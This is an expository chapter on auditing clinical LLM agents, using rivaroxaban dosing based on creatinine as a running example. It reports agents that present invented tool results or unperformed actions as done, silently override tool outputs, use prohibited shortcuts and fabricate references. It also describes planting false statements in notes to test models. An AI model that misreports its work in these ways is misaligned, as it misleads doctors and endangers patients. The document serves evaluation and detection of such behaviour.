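Replay means rerunning the recorded steps to check whether they give the recorded results. It works well for tools whose output depends only on their arguments. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, reran 10,396 logged calls to simulated tools and reproduced every result except the running dates in weather forecasts. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, did the same for every tool call in 10,881 traces. A clearance calculator is a tool of this type, so anyone with the logged arguments can confirm its result.

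Patient records are different because they change. Suppose the assistant asks for the latest creatinine on Monday and gets 1.0 mg/dL, and on Tuesday the laboratory reports 1.5. An auditor who repeats the query on Friday will get 1.5 and may wrongly conclude that the model ignored it. Corrected results and notes signed late can mislead an auditor in the same way. Gurram had the same problem with a simulated calendar that several sessions shared and altered, and had to judge those cases by what the agent had received at the time.

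The log must therefore contain the result itself, or the hospital must be able to query the record as it stood on Monday. In the Swiss deployment that Noori and colleagues describe, the log stored pointers to database cells instead of the values. Pointers save space, but they are useful for replay only if nobody overwrites the cells.

Re-running the model is even less reliable. The provider may have withdrawn the version that gave the answer, and even the same version may answer differently. Adeniji and colleagues ran 948 questions twice under identical conditions, with the models' temperature set to zero, which should remove most random variation. The two runs agreed on whether the answer was right for 99.0% of questions with one model and 92.1% with another. Arora and colleagues identify each test configuration by a code computed from the model, data and settings, but caution that two runs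 with matching codes can still give different results. If the assistant recommended 20 mg on Monday and a rerun recommends 15 mg, the auditor learns that the system can produce either dose, but not why it recommended 20 mg on Monday.

Scoring can be repeated exactly if it uses fixed rules. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a scoring program that always gives the same score to the same stored trace, so a change in score between two model versions must come from the system's behaviour, not the grader. All of this depends on an unaltered trace. Zheng and colleagues suggest linking log entries with cryptographic codes so that any later change to an entry can be detected. The *LeakBench* software keeps similar codes for its files, and a built-in test confirms that it rejects 11 kinds of tampered input.

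### The checks, in order

Clinicians write each process rubric for a single scenario, but six broader checks apply to almost any tool call. An auditor can make these checks in the order the steps happened.

**Was a tool needed?** Language models can do arithmetic and estimate dates without calling a program, and the result usually looks fine. The agents in the *Complete escape register catalog* had to calculate the age of a patient's laboratory results. Given identical data, the model wrote "11 weeks" in one run, "76 days" in another and "approximately 11 weeks" in a third. It also gave one patient's age as 85 and then 86 in consecutive runs. These differences are small, but the patient's age is an input to the Cockcroft–Gault formula, and the age of a result can decide whether a doctor orders a new test.

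The developers moved both calculations into ordinary code. The program compares each result's timestamp with the system date and labels the result current (up to 48 hours old), recent (up to 7 days), stale (up to 30 days) or profoundly stale. All the agents then read the same label. The code ran in all 81 test runs and gave identical output for identical timestamps, although those runs covered only four synthetic patients.

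A statement that something is absent also needs a tool call to support it. The assistant should write "no previous bleeding" only if it has searched for bleeding. Flynt's scoring program applies this rule to workplace records, giving little credit for a correct "no" if the agent did not look in the expected places.

One check is whether the model called the right tool. For rivaroxaban dosing, it needs the Cockcroft–Gault calculator, not an eGFR calculator. Such errors seem to depend on how many calculators a case needs. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026), which tests a system for medical calculations, reported 468 wrong input values and seven missed calculators in cases that needed one calculator. In cases that needed several, the system chose a wrong calculator 460 times, missed one 321 times and entered a wrong value 116 times.

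Software can catch tool calls that are wrong in form. *AgentEHR* (2026), for example, describes agents that called tools that did not exist or supplied arguments that did not fit the tool's specification. An argument that fits the specification but has the wrong value is much harder to catch.

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) traced 80 errors to values the model extracted wrongly from the note, and 66 to the calculator program it generated. The extraction errors clustered in calculations that need clinical interpretation, such as deciding whether a patient has a certain diagnosis or when a symptom began. A Cockcroft–Gault case went well because the note stated every value, but a hospital chart may contain dozens of creatinine values to choose from. *ART* (2026), an analysis of agents working with patient records, found that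 the agents sometimes retrieved the wrong laboratory value, often because they sorted the results incorrectly or confused dates.

Some failed tool calls return an error message, but others return what looks like an ordinary result. Many hospital systems exchange data through a standard called FHIR. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) points out that one malformed search parameter can silently return an empty list. To the model, this looks the same as the empty list for a patient who has never had a creatinine test. An auditor can tell the two apart only by reading the query.

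The surrounding software can also lose a call. In some *AgentEHR* runs, the system treated a badly formed call as a sign that the agent had finished. Adeniji and colleagues found 359 traces in which the server passed on a model's tool call as plain text, so the call never ran. Scored on its answers alone in the test without deliberate faults, that model was 52% accurate, but it was 97% accurate on the traces that the server had handled properly.

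An agent can fail a request even when its trace shows no tool errors. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) tested agents on clean and noisy versions of record queries. With GPT-5.4, 42.4% of the noisy requests failed without any tool error, compared with 20.2% of the clean ones. In some of these failures, the agent had found relevant records but used the wrong hospital stay or lost track of the order of events.

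**Was the result used?** An auditor checks this by looking for the returned value in the next tool call or in the answer. If the calculator returned 36 and the reply mentions a clearance of 54, the model took its figure from somewhere else. In the care-planning system, the developers noticed that the patient's age varied between runs. They had already written a program to calculate it, and the program worked, but no agent read its output.

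An agent may say that it has checked for drug interactions or placed an order when it has not. *PhysicianBench* tests for this by querying the patient's record, after the agent has finished, for an order with the required drug, dose and frequency. For clinical scores, its grading software computes the score from the patient's coded diagnoses and compares it with the one the agent reported.

Simply matching numbers is a poor way to check answers against tool results. Gurram tested a monitor that, among other rules, withheld any answer containing a number absent from every tool result. This rule withheld 62 answers from GPT-4o-mini. Without the monitor, the same model got only 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks. The rule performed poorly partly because it counted list numbering and fragments of dates as numbers to match.

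### One dose and two creatinine values

Suppose the patient with atrial fibrillation is a man of 75 who weighs 60 kg. His chart has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL from last year and one of 1.5 from this week. For men, the Cockcroft–Gault formula is

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

This gives 65 × 60 / (72 × 1.0), or 54 mL/min, with the old creatinine and 65 × 60 / (72 × 1.5), or 36 mL/min, with the current one. The threshold on the FDA label falls between these results, so the old value leads to a dose of 20 mg and the current one to 15 mg. The label also specifies using the patient's actual weight in the calculation. *Use of XARELTO in Renal Insufficiency*, from the manufacturer J&J (Xarelto is the brand name), advises doctors to reassess kidney function periodically, more often when it may be declining, and to adjust treatment accordingly.

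If the model passes the old creatinine to the calculator, the six checks come out as follows.

| Check | What the trace contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Was a tool needed? | The model called a calculator and did not estimate the clearance itself | Pass |
| Was it the right tool? | The calculator used the Cockcroft–Gault formula | Pass |
| Were the arguments right? | Age 75, weight 60 kg, creatinine 1.0 from last year | Fail |
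| Did the call run? | The calculator returned 54 mL/min without an error | Pass |
| Was the result used? | The model compared 54 with the threshold of 50 | Pass |
| Does the answer describe what was done? | The reply gives a clearance of 54 and a dose of 20 mg | Pass |

The auditor can catch the error only by comparing the creatinine value in the tool call's arguments with the chart. A format check would accept 1.0, which is an ordinary value. The reply would also look convincing to the doctor, because the arithmetic is right and the dose follows from the label.

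The trace can also help locate the mistake. If the record query returned both values and the model copied the older one, the log is enough to prove it. If the query covered only last year, the calculator's input matches what the query returned, and the faulty argument is the query's date range. The auditor then has to open the chart to discover that a newer value existed. The laboratory may also have released the 1.5 an hour after the query, in which case the timestamps would show that the system used the best value available at the time.

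Zheng and colleagues suggest tying dosing rules to the most recent laboratory result, so that the software itself compares a proposed order with the latest value. Such a rule would stop this error before the doctor saw the reply, but it would need exceptions. The Cockcroft–Gault formula assumes a stable creatinine, so if this man's level had risen from 1.0 to 1.5 in two days, neither clearance estimate would be reliable and a doctor would have to judge the dose.

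Old laboratory values have already distorted the output of a model used in a hospital, though not a language model. Noori and colleagues logged an early-warning model that predicts circulatory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The falling score could have reassured staff, even though it reflected a lack of recent tests. Earlier testing had suggested only a minor effect because it left out time points with missing measurements. The team could see the problem because the log included the time since each measurement.

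### What agents do with a wrong value

Even a capable model may not notice an outdated creatinine result by itself. The most detailed evidence on this comes from two studies of general-purpose agents. Neither is clinical, so their percentages do not apply to hospitals, but they show how these errors occur.

Gurram tested agents on simulated tools for weather, calendars, shopping and invented patient records. In the main experiment, each agent did the same task twice. In one run, after the model wrote its first tool call, the software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London, another patient's identifier or a date moved by 180 days. The agent then received the result of the altered call and continued the task.

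Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs whose altered run had at least one working call and no rejected calls, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The second comparison is less rigorous because it selects runs by what happened after the change, but it is closer to the creatinine case. In 157 of the 286 runs whose answers went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. The agents could have noticed that they had received Manchester's weather, but they seldom acted on it.

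These models are old, and the prompt did not specify exactly which arguments each tool took, which partly explains the high error rate even in unaltered runs. The scoring method also greatly affected the measured increase in errors, which appeared to be only 2.5 points when three LLM judges scored the same pairs by majority vote. The judges had a description of each task but not the correct values, so they could not tell a right temperature from a wrong one.

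Some agents reported results without running any tool. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and one small open model to 42.5% for another open model, and Gurram regards these figures as lower limits. The surrounding software was largely the cause. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs without a tool call, the model wrote its tool request and final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and stopped before running the request. One model called tools in 61% of runs under this arrangement but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. A hospital that finds invented results in its traces should therefore examine the software before replacing the model.

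This behaviour can also make a system look robust. Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed almost unaffected by the altered arguments, with an error rate of about 95% in both conditions. But it ran no tool in 165 of the 175 runs in the altered condition, so the software usually had no call to alter.

Adeniji and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the call is right but the tool returns a wrong result. Eight models solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a slightly wrong result 15% of the time, such as 29 for a sum that comes to 30. The models often continued with a different number, usually the right one, without calling the calculator again or mentioning the discrepancy. This silent override accounted for 10% to 85% of the faults the researchers could follow, depending on the model. These figures are approximate because human reviewers found that the automatic test for silent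 overrides missed 29% to 50% of them.

In arithmetic, a model that silently overrides a faulty tool result corrects the answer. The same behavior would be more worrying in a hospital, because a model that can replace a faulty clearance value without comment might also replace a correct one. The doctor would then see a figure that appears to come from the calculator but actually comes from the model.

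The models used wrong tool results more often when they could not work out the answer themselves. In a chemistry task, five of them looked up the energies of molecules, and the lookup sometimes returned a wrong value. They used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases where the researchers could tell, and repeated the lookup in only 2 of 718. When the first lookup was wrong, accuracy fell to between 2% and 4%. In this task, the models also used the calculator's wrong results 63% of the time, compared with 11% in arithmetic, and never repeated a faulty calculation. Adeniji and colleagues claim only the direction of this difference, because the numbers and the faults were not the same in the two tasks.

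A creatinine result is more like a molecule's energy than a sum, because the model can't work out what this patient's creatinine should be. It therefore has little reason to doubt the value it receives. The date beside the value offers a clue that was missing from the energies, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on the model to notice it.

### Logged actions and written reasoning

The log is stronger evidence than a model's written reasoning because it doesn't depend on what the model reports. In Gurram's study, the agents that invented results described them as if a tool had returned them, and only the log could show that no tool had run.

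A reader can be misled even with the trace available. In one case Flynt describes, two leading LLM judges scored a plausible answer 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. A rule-based program that checked the log for that document gave the answer zero. Flynt therefore scores only observable actions, noting that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Some commercial providers also do not return the model's full reasoning.

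Written reasoning is still useful because a sentence such as "the latest creatinine is 1.0" shows the auditor which value to look up first. Adeniji and colleagues found two traces in which a model's written reasoning identified a tool's result as wrong, but the model did not run the tool again. An audit of the calls alone would not have shown that the error had been identified.

Interpreting the log can also introduce errors. The log records that a call ran at 10:42 with certain arguments, but whether the model was checking its work is a judgement. Adeniji and colleagues used a rule that counted any repeated calculation as verification, and it agreed with a human reviewer only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.29). In most of the disagreements, the rule wrongly counted a calculation as verification, for example when a model was stuck in a loop and kept sending the same one. Two people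 who labelled traces without seeing the automatic labels agreed with each other no better. An auditor can therefore report with confidence that the assistant queried the creatinine twice, but should be more cautious about concluding that it double-checked the value.

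## Whether the right evidence was retrieved

A search can run without error and still return the wrong material. For the rivaroxaban question, the assistant might never look for the patient's weight, or it might rank the label's dosing passage eleventh when only the top five passages go into the prompt. It might retrieve a creatinine from another patient or another year, or a dosing table that the manufacturer has since replaced. Even if it retrieves the right note, the doctor who wrote it may have gotten the dose wrong.

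An auditor can catch a missing query or a wrong patient identifier from the trace. To find a relevant passage that ranked too low, the auditor needs a log of the full ranking or has to run the search again. An outdated or false document looks like a good one in the log, so the auditor has to examine the document itself.

### Precision, recall and coverage

A search engine returns a ranked list, and the system passes the top *k* items to the model. Two standard measures describe those items:

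precision@*k* = relevant passages in the top *k* / *k*

recall@*k* = relevant passages in the top *k* / all relevant passages in the collection

Suppose four passages matter for our patient: the label's dosing rule, its instruction to use actual weight, this week's creatinine and the latest weight. The system gives the model five passages, which include only the dosing rule and the creatinine. Precision@5 is 2/5, or 40%, and recall@5 is 2/4, or 50%. If the weight is ranked eighth and the instruction twelfth, giving the model ten passages raises recall to 75% but lowers precision to 30%, because seven of the ten are irrelevant.

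The scores count every passage equally, although some matter more than others. Nobody can calculate the clearance if the patient's weight was not retrieved, but a model might well use the actual weight even if the instruction to do so was not retrieved. An auditor should therefore read the list of missed passages as well as the score.

Recall also requires a count of every relevant passage in the collection, which nobody has for millions of articles. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) counted facts instead. They broke expert answers to 200 medical questions into 1,924 "must-have statements", each a fact that an adequate answer needs. Medical experts judged which retrieved passages supported which statements. The measure is the share of must-have statements that at least one of the top *k* passages supports.

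Agents choose where to look, so a broader measure, retrieval coverage, is useful for them. It is the share of the sources needed for a question that the system consulted. If the dose requires the label, the laboratory results and the weight record, an agent that queries only the first two has a retrieval coverage of 67%. Even if it retrieved every relevant passage from the label, it would still lack the information in the weight record.

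### Deciding what the system should have found

All these measures depend on a list of what the question needed, and the choice of method for writing that list affects the score.

Kim and colleagues started from expert answers, which is slow but doesn't depend on what any system found. For each scenario in CliniCARE-Bench, Chatrath and colleagues listed three to nine tables of the patient database and one to four governing documents, meaning the guidelines, protocols or quality measures whose rules decide the case. Two clinicians vetted each scenario. With these lists, a program can score retrieval coverage from the log without an LLM judge, but an agent loses credit for skipping a listed table even if it found the same fact in a discharge summary.

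Another method is to write the questions from a known document. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions from the German guideline on oral cavity cancer, so they knew in advance which section held each answer. Their search tool combined matching by meaning with matching by keyword, reordered the best 20 passages and gave the model the top five. Recall@5 was 92%.

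The search that Kim and colleagues tested did far worse. Only 21.8% of its top 16 passages were relevant, 31% of the questions got no relevant passage, and the passages together supported 40.7% of the must-have statements. Differences between the search tools may explain some of this gap, but the tasks also differed greatly. Vollmer and colleagues searched a single 156-page guideline with questions written from it, while Kim and colleagues searched a mixed medical collection with patients' questions and examination-style cases. A hospital that tests its search with questions written from the guideline will probably overestimate how well the search works, because doctors do not write their questions that way.

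The list can also come from the systems' own answers. Krump, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models' Responses to Clinical Questions*, put twelve questions to eight commercial tools, including OpenEvidence. They had ChatGPT extract the key concepts from all the answers and sorted these into "must-have" and "nice-to-have". No tool consistently covered all of them, and the tools did not differ significantly. Pooling the answers takes little effort, but it can't detect a gap that all eight tools share, because the missing fact won't be on the list.

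### The right table and the wrong dates

A list of sources has to specify dates as well as places. In the CliniCARE-Bench scenario on kidney injury after a CT scan, the agent must compare creatinine after the scan with the lowest value from 3 to 12 months before admission. The agent may use the admission value as the baseline only if there is no earlier one.

Chatrath and colleagues count a source as consulted only if the query was for the correct patient and, where relevant, the correct admission and time window. Suppose a patient had a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL six months before admission, 1.4 on admission and 1.5 on the day after the scan. The rise from baseline is 0.6, twice the 0.3 needed for a verdict of Yes. An agent that searches only the current admission takes 1.4 as the baseline, finds a rise of 0.1 and answers No. A check that ignored dates would still pass this agent, because it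 queried the right table for the right patient.

A query that meets these conditions counts even if it returns nothing. In another scenario, the question is whether a patient had a CT or MRI during a particular intensive-care stay. If the orders for that stay are complete and include no imaging orders, the correct verdict is No, and the empty search result is the evidence for it.

Before treating an empty result as evidence that an event didn't happen, the auditor must check that the query was correctly formed and used the right patient and dates, and that the source would have contained a record of the event. For example, a hospital's order table can show that its own staff ordered no scan that week, but not that the patient never had one elsewhere.

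### What the agents looked up and left out

Retrieval coverage ranged from 68.9% to 90.0% across the sixteen systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested. The table shows five of these systems, with all values in per cent. Finding coverage is the share of required findings that the report addressed. Document precision is the share of a report's cited policy documents that govern the case, and document recall is the share of the governing documents that the report cites.

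| System | Retrieval coverage | Finding coverage | Document precision | Document recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 90.0 | 76.7 | 81.8 | 53.1 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8 | 76.3 | 78.6 | 58.6 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 76.4 | 70.3 | 75.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 82.1 | 73.2 | 89.9 | 44.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9 | 60.4 | 78.5 | 40.7 | 72.7 |

Retrieval coverage measures only whether a system had the evidence it needed to answer correctly. Kimi K2.7 Code consulted the largest share of the required sources but had the fourth-lowest accuracy of the sixteen systems. It often opened the right table and then failed to report what the case required from it. Gemini 3.1 Pro consulted the smallest share but was six points more accurate than Kimi, which is consistent with its record of reaching correct verdicts through prohibited shortcuts.

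The systems were more uniformly weak on policy documents, often leaving out ones that applied. Document precision was between 76% and 90% for all sixteen systems, so most of the documents they cited applied, but document recall was between 41% and 70%. When a case has two governing documents, a system with 50% recall has typically cited one and left out the other, which may contain the exception that changes the verdict. Averaging precision and recall into one score would hide the low recall, because the high precision would offset it.

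Document recall counts only the documents that the report cites, so a document that the agent read but did not cite counts as missing. An auditor can check the logged calls to the policy tools to see whether the agent opened the document. If it never did, the search needs attention; otherwise the problem is in the report or in how the agent weighed what it read.

When Chatrath and colleagues took the policy documents away from five systems on a subset of 148 cases, accuracy changed by between −4.7 and +2.7 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from chance. Models probably know the main published guidelines from training, and some of the questions name the standard to apply, but neither would help with a hospital's own protocol or a threshold that changed last month. Kim and colleagues likewise point out that benchmarks seldom include the new guidelines, local protocols and patient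 records that are the main reasons for adding a search.

### What a missing source costs

Finding the exact source matters a great deal when a model doesn't already know the answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o write questions from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which combine the available studies on a medical question. GPT-5 answered 67.8% of them correctly without any documents. Wang and Chen then asked 500 of the missed questions again with different material in the prompt.

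GPT-5 got 79% of the missed questions right when given the "gold" abstract, the one the question came from. It got 23% right when given the three PubMed abstracts closest in meaning to the question, and 10% when given random abstracts. Wang and Chen attribute the 10% to ordinary variation between runs.

The 23% suggests that related articles are a poor substitute for the source that settles the question. It doesn't measure how well PubMed search works, because the researchers deliberately removed the original review from the results. The 79% may be a little low. When Wang and Chen checked 100 of the generated questions, 86 had answers fully consistent with the abstract, and a model would tend to be marked wrong on questions with a faulty answer key.

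Kim and colleagues counted a passage as relevant only if it contained a fact that the answer needed. Auditors can apply the same test, which is stricter than checking for the right topic. All three PubMed abstracts would look relevant to someone skimming the results for topic alone.

Wang and Chen report these figures only for questions that GPT-5 had missed, so the figures can't show how often a retrieved passage turns a right answer into a wrong one. Kim and colleagues found signs that this happens. On 1,278 published clinical cases, adding an ordinary search lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points. Models also left out facts they had included when answering without a search, particularly when the search found nothing to support those facts. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and a small model used them in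 its reply.

They then improved the search in two ways. The model first wrote out its reasoning, which the system used to compose a better query, and a filter trained on the experts' judgements removed irrelevant passages. GPT-5.4 regained most of the accuracy it had lost, though it still did no better than without a search. The smallest model gained about five points over the ordinary search. But when experts examined 27 of that model's cases, six had no relevant passage among the top eight, compared with five before the improvements. Checking accuracy alone would have missed these search failures.

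One of those failures shows why auditors should read the query as well as the results. A child had ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection, but the model first guessed a parvovirus. The rewritten query searched for evidence on parvovirus and returned nothing about ehrlichiosis. Because the error was in the query, the retrieved passages may have matched it perfectly.

### Relevant, recent and false

A passage can pass every check described so far and still be untrue. Omar, Sorin and colleagues studied how models handle such passages in a paper published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, which led the study, describes three sets of material: real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. The researchers worded each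 case in several ways, from neutral to emotionally charged or leading.

In one discharge note, the false sentence advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance.

Accounts of the study's size conflict. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also reports 20 models, and the Mount Sinai release reports nine models and more than a million prompts. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that models accepted the false information about 32% of the time overall, almost 47% of the time in discharge notes and 9% of the time for the Reddit myths.

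Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison between notes and Reddit posts only partly supports this, because the claims also differed. The models' training data probably included common health myths along with their rebuttals, whereas nobody had rebutted the recommendations that the researchers invented. For a hospital, the rate for discharge notes is the worrying one under either explanation, because its system reads those documents.

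The researchers put the false text directly into the prompt, so the rates measure what happens after retrieval. In a hospital system, a search would be correct to return that note, because it belongs to the right patient and addresses the question. Returning it would raise the precision score. An audit that grades sources only for relevance therefore gives a system credit for retrieving false information.

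Source quality needs a separate check, which in a patient's record usually means comparing a statement with something closer to the original event. If a discharge letter reports normal kidney function, the auditor can look up the creatinine. If it lists 20 mg of rivaroxaban, the auditor can check the dose against the prescription record and use the drug label to see whether it suits the patient's creatinine clearance. Agreement between notes is weak support, because the same sentence in three notes may be a single mistake that was copied.

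Hospitals can also test for the problem before it occurs. Omar suggests using the study's dataset as a stress test to measure how often a model passes on a lie. With a retrieval system, a tester could plant a false sentence in a note in an invented patient's record, then read the trace to see whether the system fetched the note, whether it checked any other source, and whether it used the sentence in its answer. It would be sensible to repeat the test for each new model. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to be less susceptible, but there were exceptions.

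### Checking the document collection

Some errors are in the document collection before anyone asks a question, so an auditor can look for them without examining any traces.

| Check | What to establish | How it could fail for rivaroxaban |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which edition the collection holds, and whether it is the current one | The index contains both the old and the new label |
| Date | When the evidence appeared, as distinct from when someone added the file | A file added this year contains a review written before the label changed |
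| Authority | Who issued the document, and for which country, patients and condition | The passage gives the dose for a different condition |
| Retraction | Whether the journal has withdrawn the article | The index holds a copy made before the withdrawal |
| Conflict | Whether documents give different answers to one question | One document doses by creatinine clearance and another by eGFR |

Vollmer and colleagues record the guideline's version by giving its register number and date, March 2021, and publishing the text as their software divided it. The date matters because they ran their tests in 2025 and 2026. The 92% recall measures how well the search found the right section of the 2021 edition, and would be the same if a newer edition had changed the recommendation.

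Ranking search results by similarity does not screen out outdated articles, since an old article on a drug uses much the same words as a new one. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) turned the headings of official Australian medicine leaflets into questions, retrieved PubMed abstracts from different publication years, and compared how outdated or contradictory abstracts affected the models' answers. It concludes that similarity alone is not enough for reliable medical retrieval, and calls for filters that detect contradictions.

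Comparing documents that answer the same question makes more sense than discarding everything older than a certain date, which would be simpler but would also remove old findings that still hold. The comparison needs written rules for which document takes precedence, for example the current label over a review article. If no rule settles the conflict, the answer should give both positions with their dates. The 157 studies in Zhao and colleagues' review rarely examined contradictory sources, which suggests that few developers test for this.

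Articles in the index need to be checked repeatedly for retraction, because a journal may retract an article years after publication. PubMed marks retracted articles, but a hospital that copied the abstracts into its own index will not have the mark unless it checks its article numbers against PubMed's current records. If the traces also store those numbers, the hospital can find past answers that relied on a retracted article.

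Restricting the collection to authoritative documents can also lower accuracy. In tests by Kim and colleagues, using only medical reference works lowered accuracy on the published clinical cases, as did using only Wikipedia. Of the collections they tried, only the combined one helped both models tested on every type of question. They recommend comparing the system with the same model without retrieval, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, search engine, collection or intended use changes. Even adding one guideline can move a passage from fifth to sixth in the ranking, and a system that passes on only the top five will then no longer use it.

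## Whether the cited source supports the claim

Suppose the assistant retrieves the right drug label, recommends 15 mg of rivaroxaban and cites the label. The doctor may take the citation as proof and never open the label. An auditor has to open it and work out how much of the recommendation it supports.

### Five levels of a citation check

A citation can fail at five levels. An auditor can start with the cheapest checks, because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything.

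| What to establish | How to check it | How it could fail for rivaroxaban |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Look up the title in a database | The model cites an article that nobody wrote |
| The reference leads to it | Follow the link or article number | The number belongs to a paper on another drug |
| The system retrieved it in this run | Compare the citation with the log | The label is real, but the system never opened it |
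| The passage bears on the claim | Read the passage | The link opens the label's storage instructions |
| The passage supports the claim in full | Compare every detail, including dose, population and date | The passage gives a 15 mg dose, but for a different condition |

A program can do most of the checking at the first three levels, but a person or an LLM judge has to read the passage for the last two.

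Earlier studies concentrated on the levels that are easiest to check. Aljamaan and Malki (2024) scored references from six chatbots on six bibliographic details and on relevance to the prompt's keywords, but these scores don't show whether an article supports the sentence it follows. *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological disease, usefully distinguished a real source that lacks the information from a link that opens the wrong page, even though that page contains the information. The second error requires only a corrected link.

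Language models still invent references. Kutluay and Kondil (2026), in *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, turned on web search and asked ChatGPT-5.3 to describe the treatment of open fractures, then to give three PubMed references for each of 15 topics. Of the 45 references, 11 were fully accurate and 19 were real but had errors such as a wrong article number. They could not match the other 15 to any PubMed article, though some may have been books or guidelines. By contrast, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in lists of up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh place.

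The fracture study covers a single session, so its percentages are rough. The model also had to supply references for text it had already written, which may be harder than writing from retrieved articles. A hospital should run this check on reference lists as long as those its own system produces, even if the system's answers are accurate. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored higher than the average senior resident on an orthopaedic examination, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, and the problem affected right and wrong answers alike.

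### Checking an answer claim by claim

Claim support means that the passage cited for a statement substantiates it, for the right patient and time. A single verdict on a whole answer is too coarse to measure this, since one paragraph may contain four sound statements and one invention. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* makes this case for medical RAG systems, where existing methods do not validate and trace each claim in a long answer. Claim-level checking takes four steps:

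1. Split the answer into single claims, each of which could be right or wrong on its own.
2. Pair each claim with the passage cited for it.
3. Label the claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable from that passage.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

For the 75-year-old man whose creatinine rose from 1.0 mg/dL last year to 1.5 this week, the assistant might write: "Creatinine was 1.5 mg/dL this week, which gives a clearance of 36 mL/min. The label's dose at this clearance is 15 mg once daily with the evening meal. He has no history of bleeding, and his kidney function is unchanged since last year."

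| Claim | Cited evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine was 1.5 mg/dL this week | This week's laboratory result | Supported |
| Clearance is 36 mL/min | The calculator's result | Supported |
| The label's dose is 15 mg once daily with the evening meal | The label's dosing passage for atrial fibrillation | Supported |
| He has no history of bleeding | A discharge letter that does not mention bleeding | Unverifiable |
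| Kidney function is unchanged since last year | Both creatinine results | Contradicted |

Of the five claims, three (60%) are supported, one is contradicted, and one is unverifiable. A low share does not prove that the recommendation is wrong, and here the dose still follows from the drug label. How each claim was classified is more informative than the percentage. If creatinine rose in the past few days, a reader who accepts the contradicted claim would not realize that the clearance estimate is unreliable. The unverifiable claim should be checked by searching the chart.

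The share of supported claims also depends on how the auditor splits the answer into claims. If the dose, the frequency and the evening meal count as separate claims, five of seven are supported, or 71%. In CliniCARE-Bench, the LLM judge split the same report differently each time. When Chatrath and colleagues graded the same reports again, the average shares changed by up to 2 percentage points, so they treat smaller differences between systems as noise.

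The auditor also needs a rule for claims without a citation. Chatrath and colleagues count them as unsupported. If the auditor left them out, a system could score higher by citing sources only for its safest statements.

### Patient records and policies in CliniCARE-Bench

Chatrath and colleagues checked the sixteen systems' citations at two levels. A program tested whether each patient, admission or note number in a report had appeared in the evidence from that run. An LLM judge then labelled the claims. They ran a similar pair of checks on citations to guidelines and policies, which had to name a document and a range of lines. The table gives results for six of the systems, in per cent.

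| System | Agent software | Record numbers found in the run | Claims supported | Policy citations that lead to a real passage | Policy citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 100.0 | 96.5 | 99.9 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 99.7 | 96.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | opencode | 99.7 | 94.0 | 99.8 | 61.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | opencode | 99.2 | 91.2 | 97.6 | 47.1 |
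| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 99.6 | 89.3 | 98.4 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 98.5 | 88.4 | 100.0 | 56.4 |

In all sixteen systems, 98.5% to 100% of the record numbers were valid. Checking validity would catch a system that had begun to invent record numbers, but it can't help a buyer choose between these systems.

Claim support varied more, depending on the agent software. It averaged 96.5% for the five models in OpenAI's Codex, 92.2% for the six in the open-source opencode, 89.8% in Google's Gemini CLI and 87.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Within each company's software, the models were at most 1.5 points apart, even though some were much more capable than others. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the software largely determines whether a reader can trace a claim to its evidence, and the model determines whether the verdict is right.

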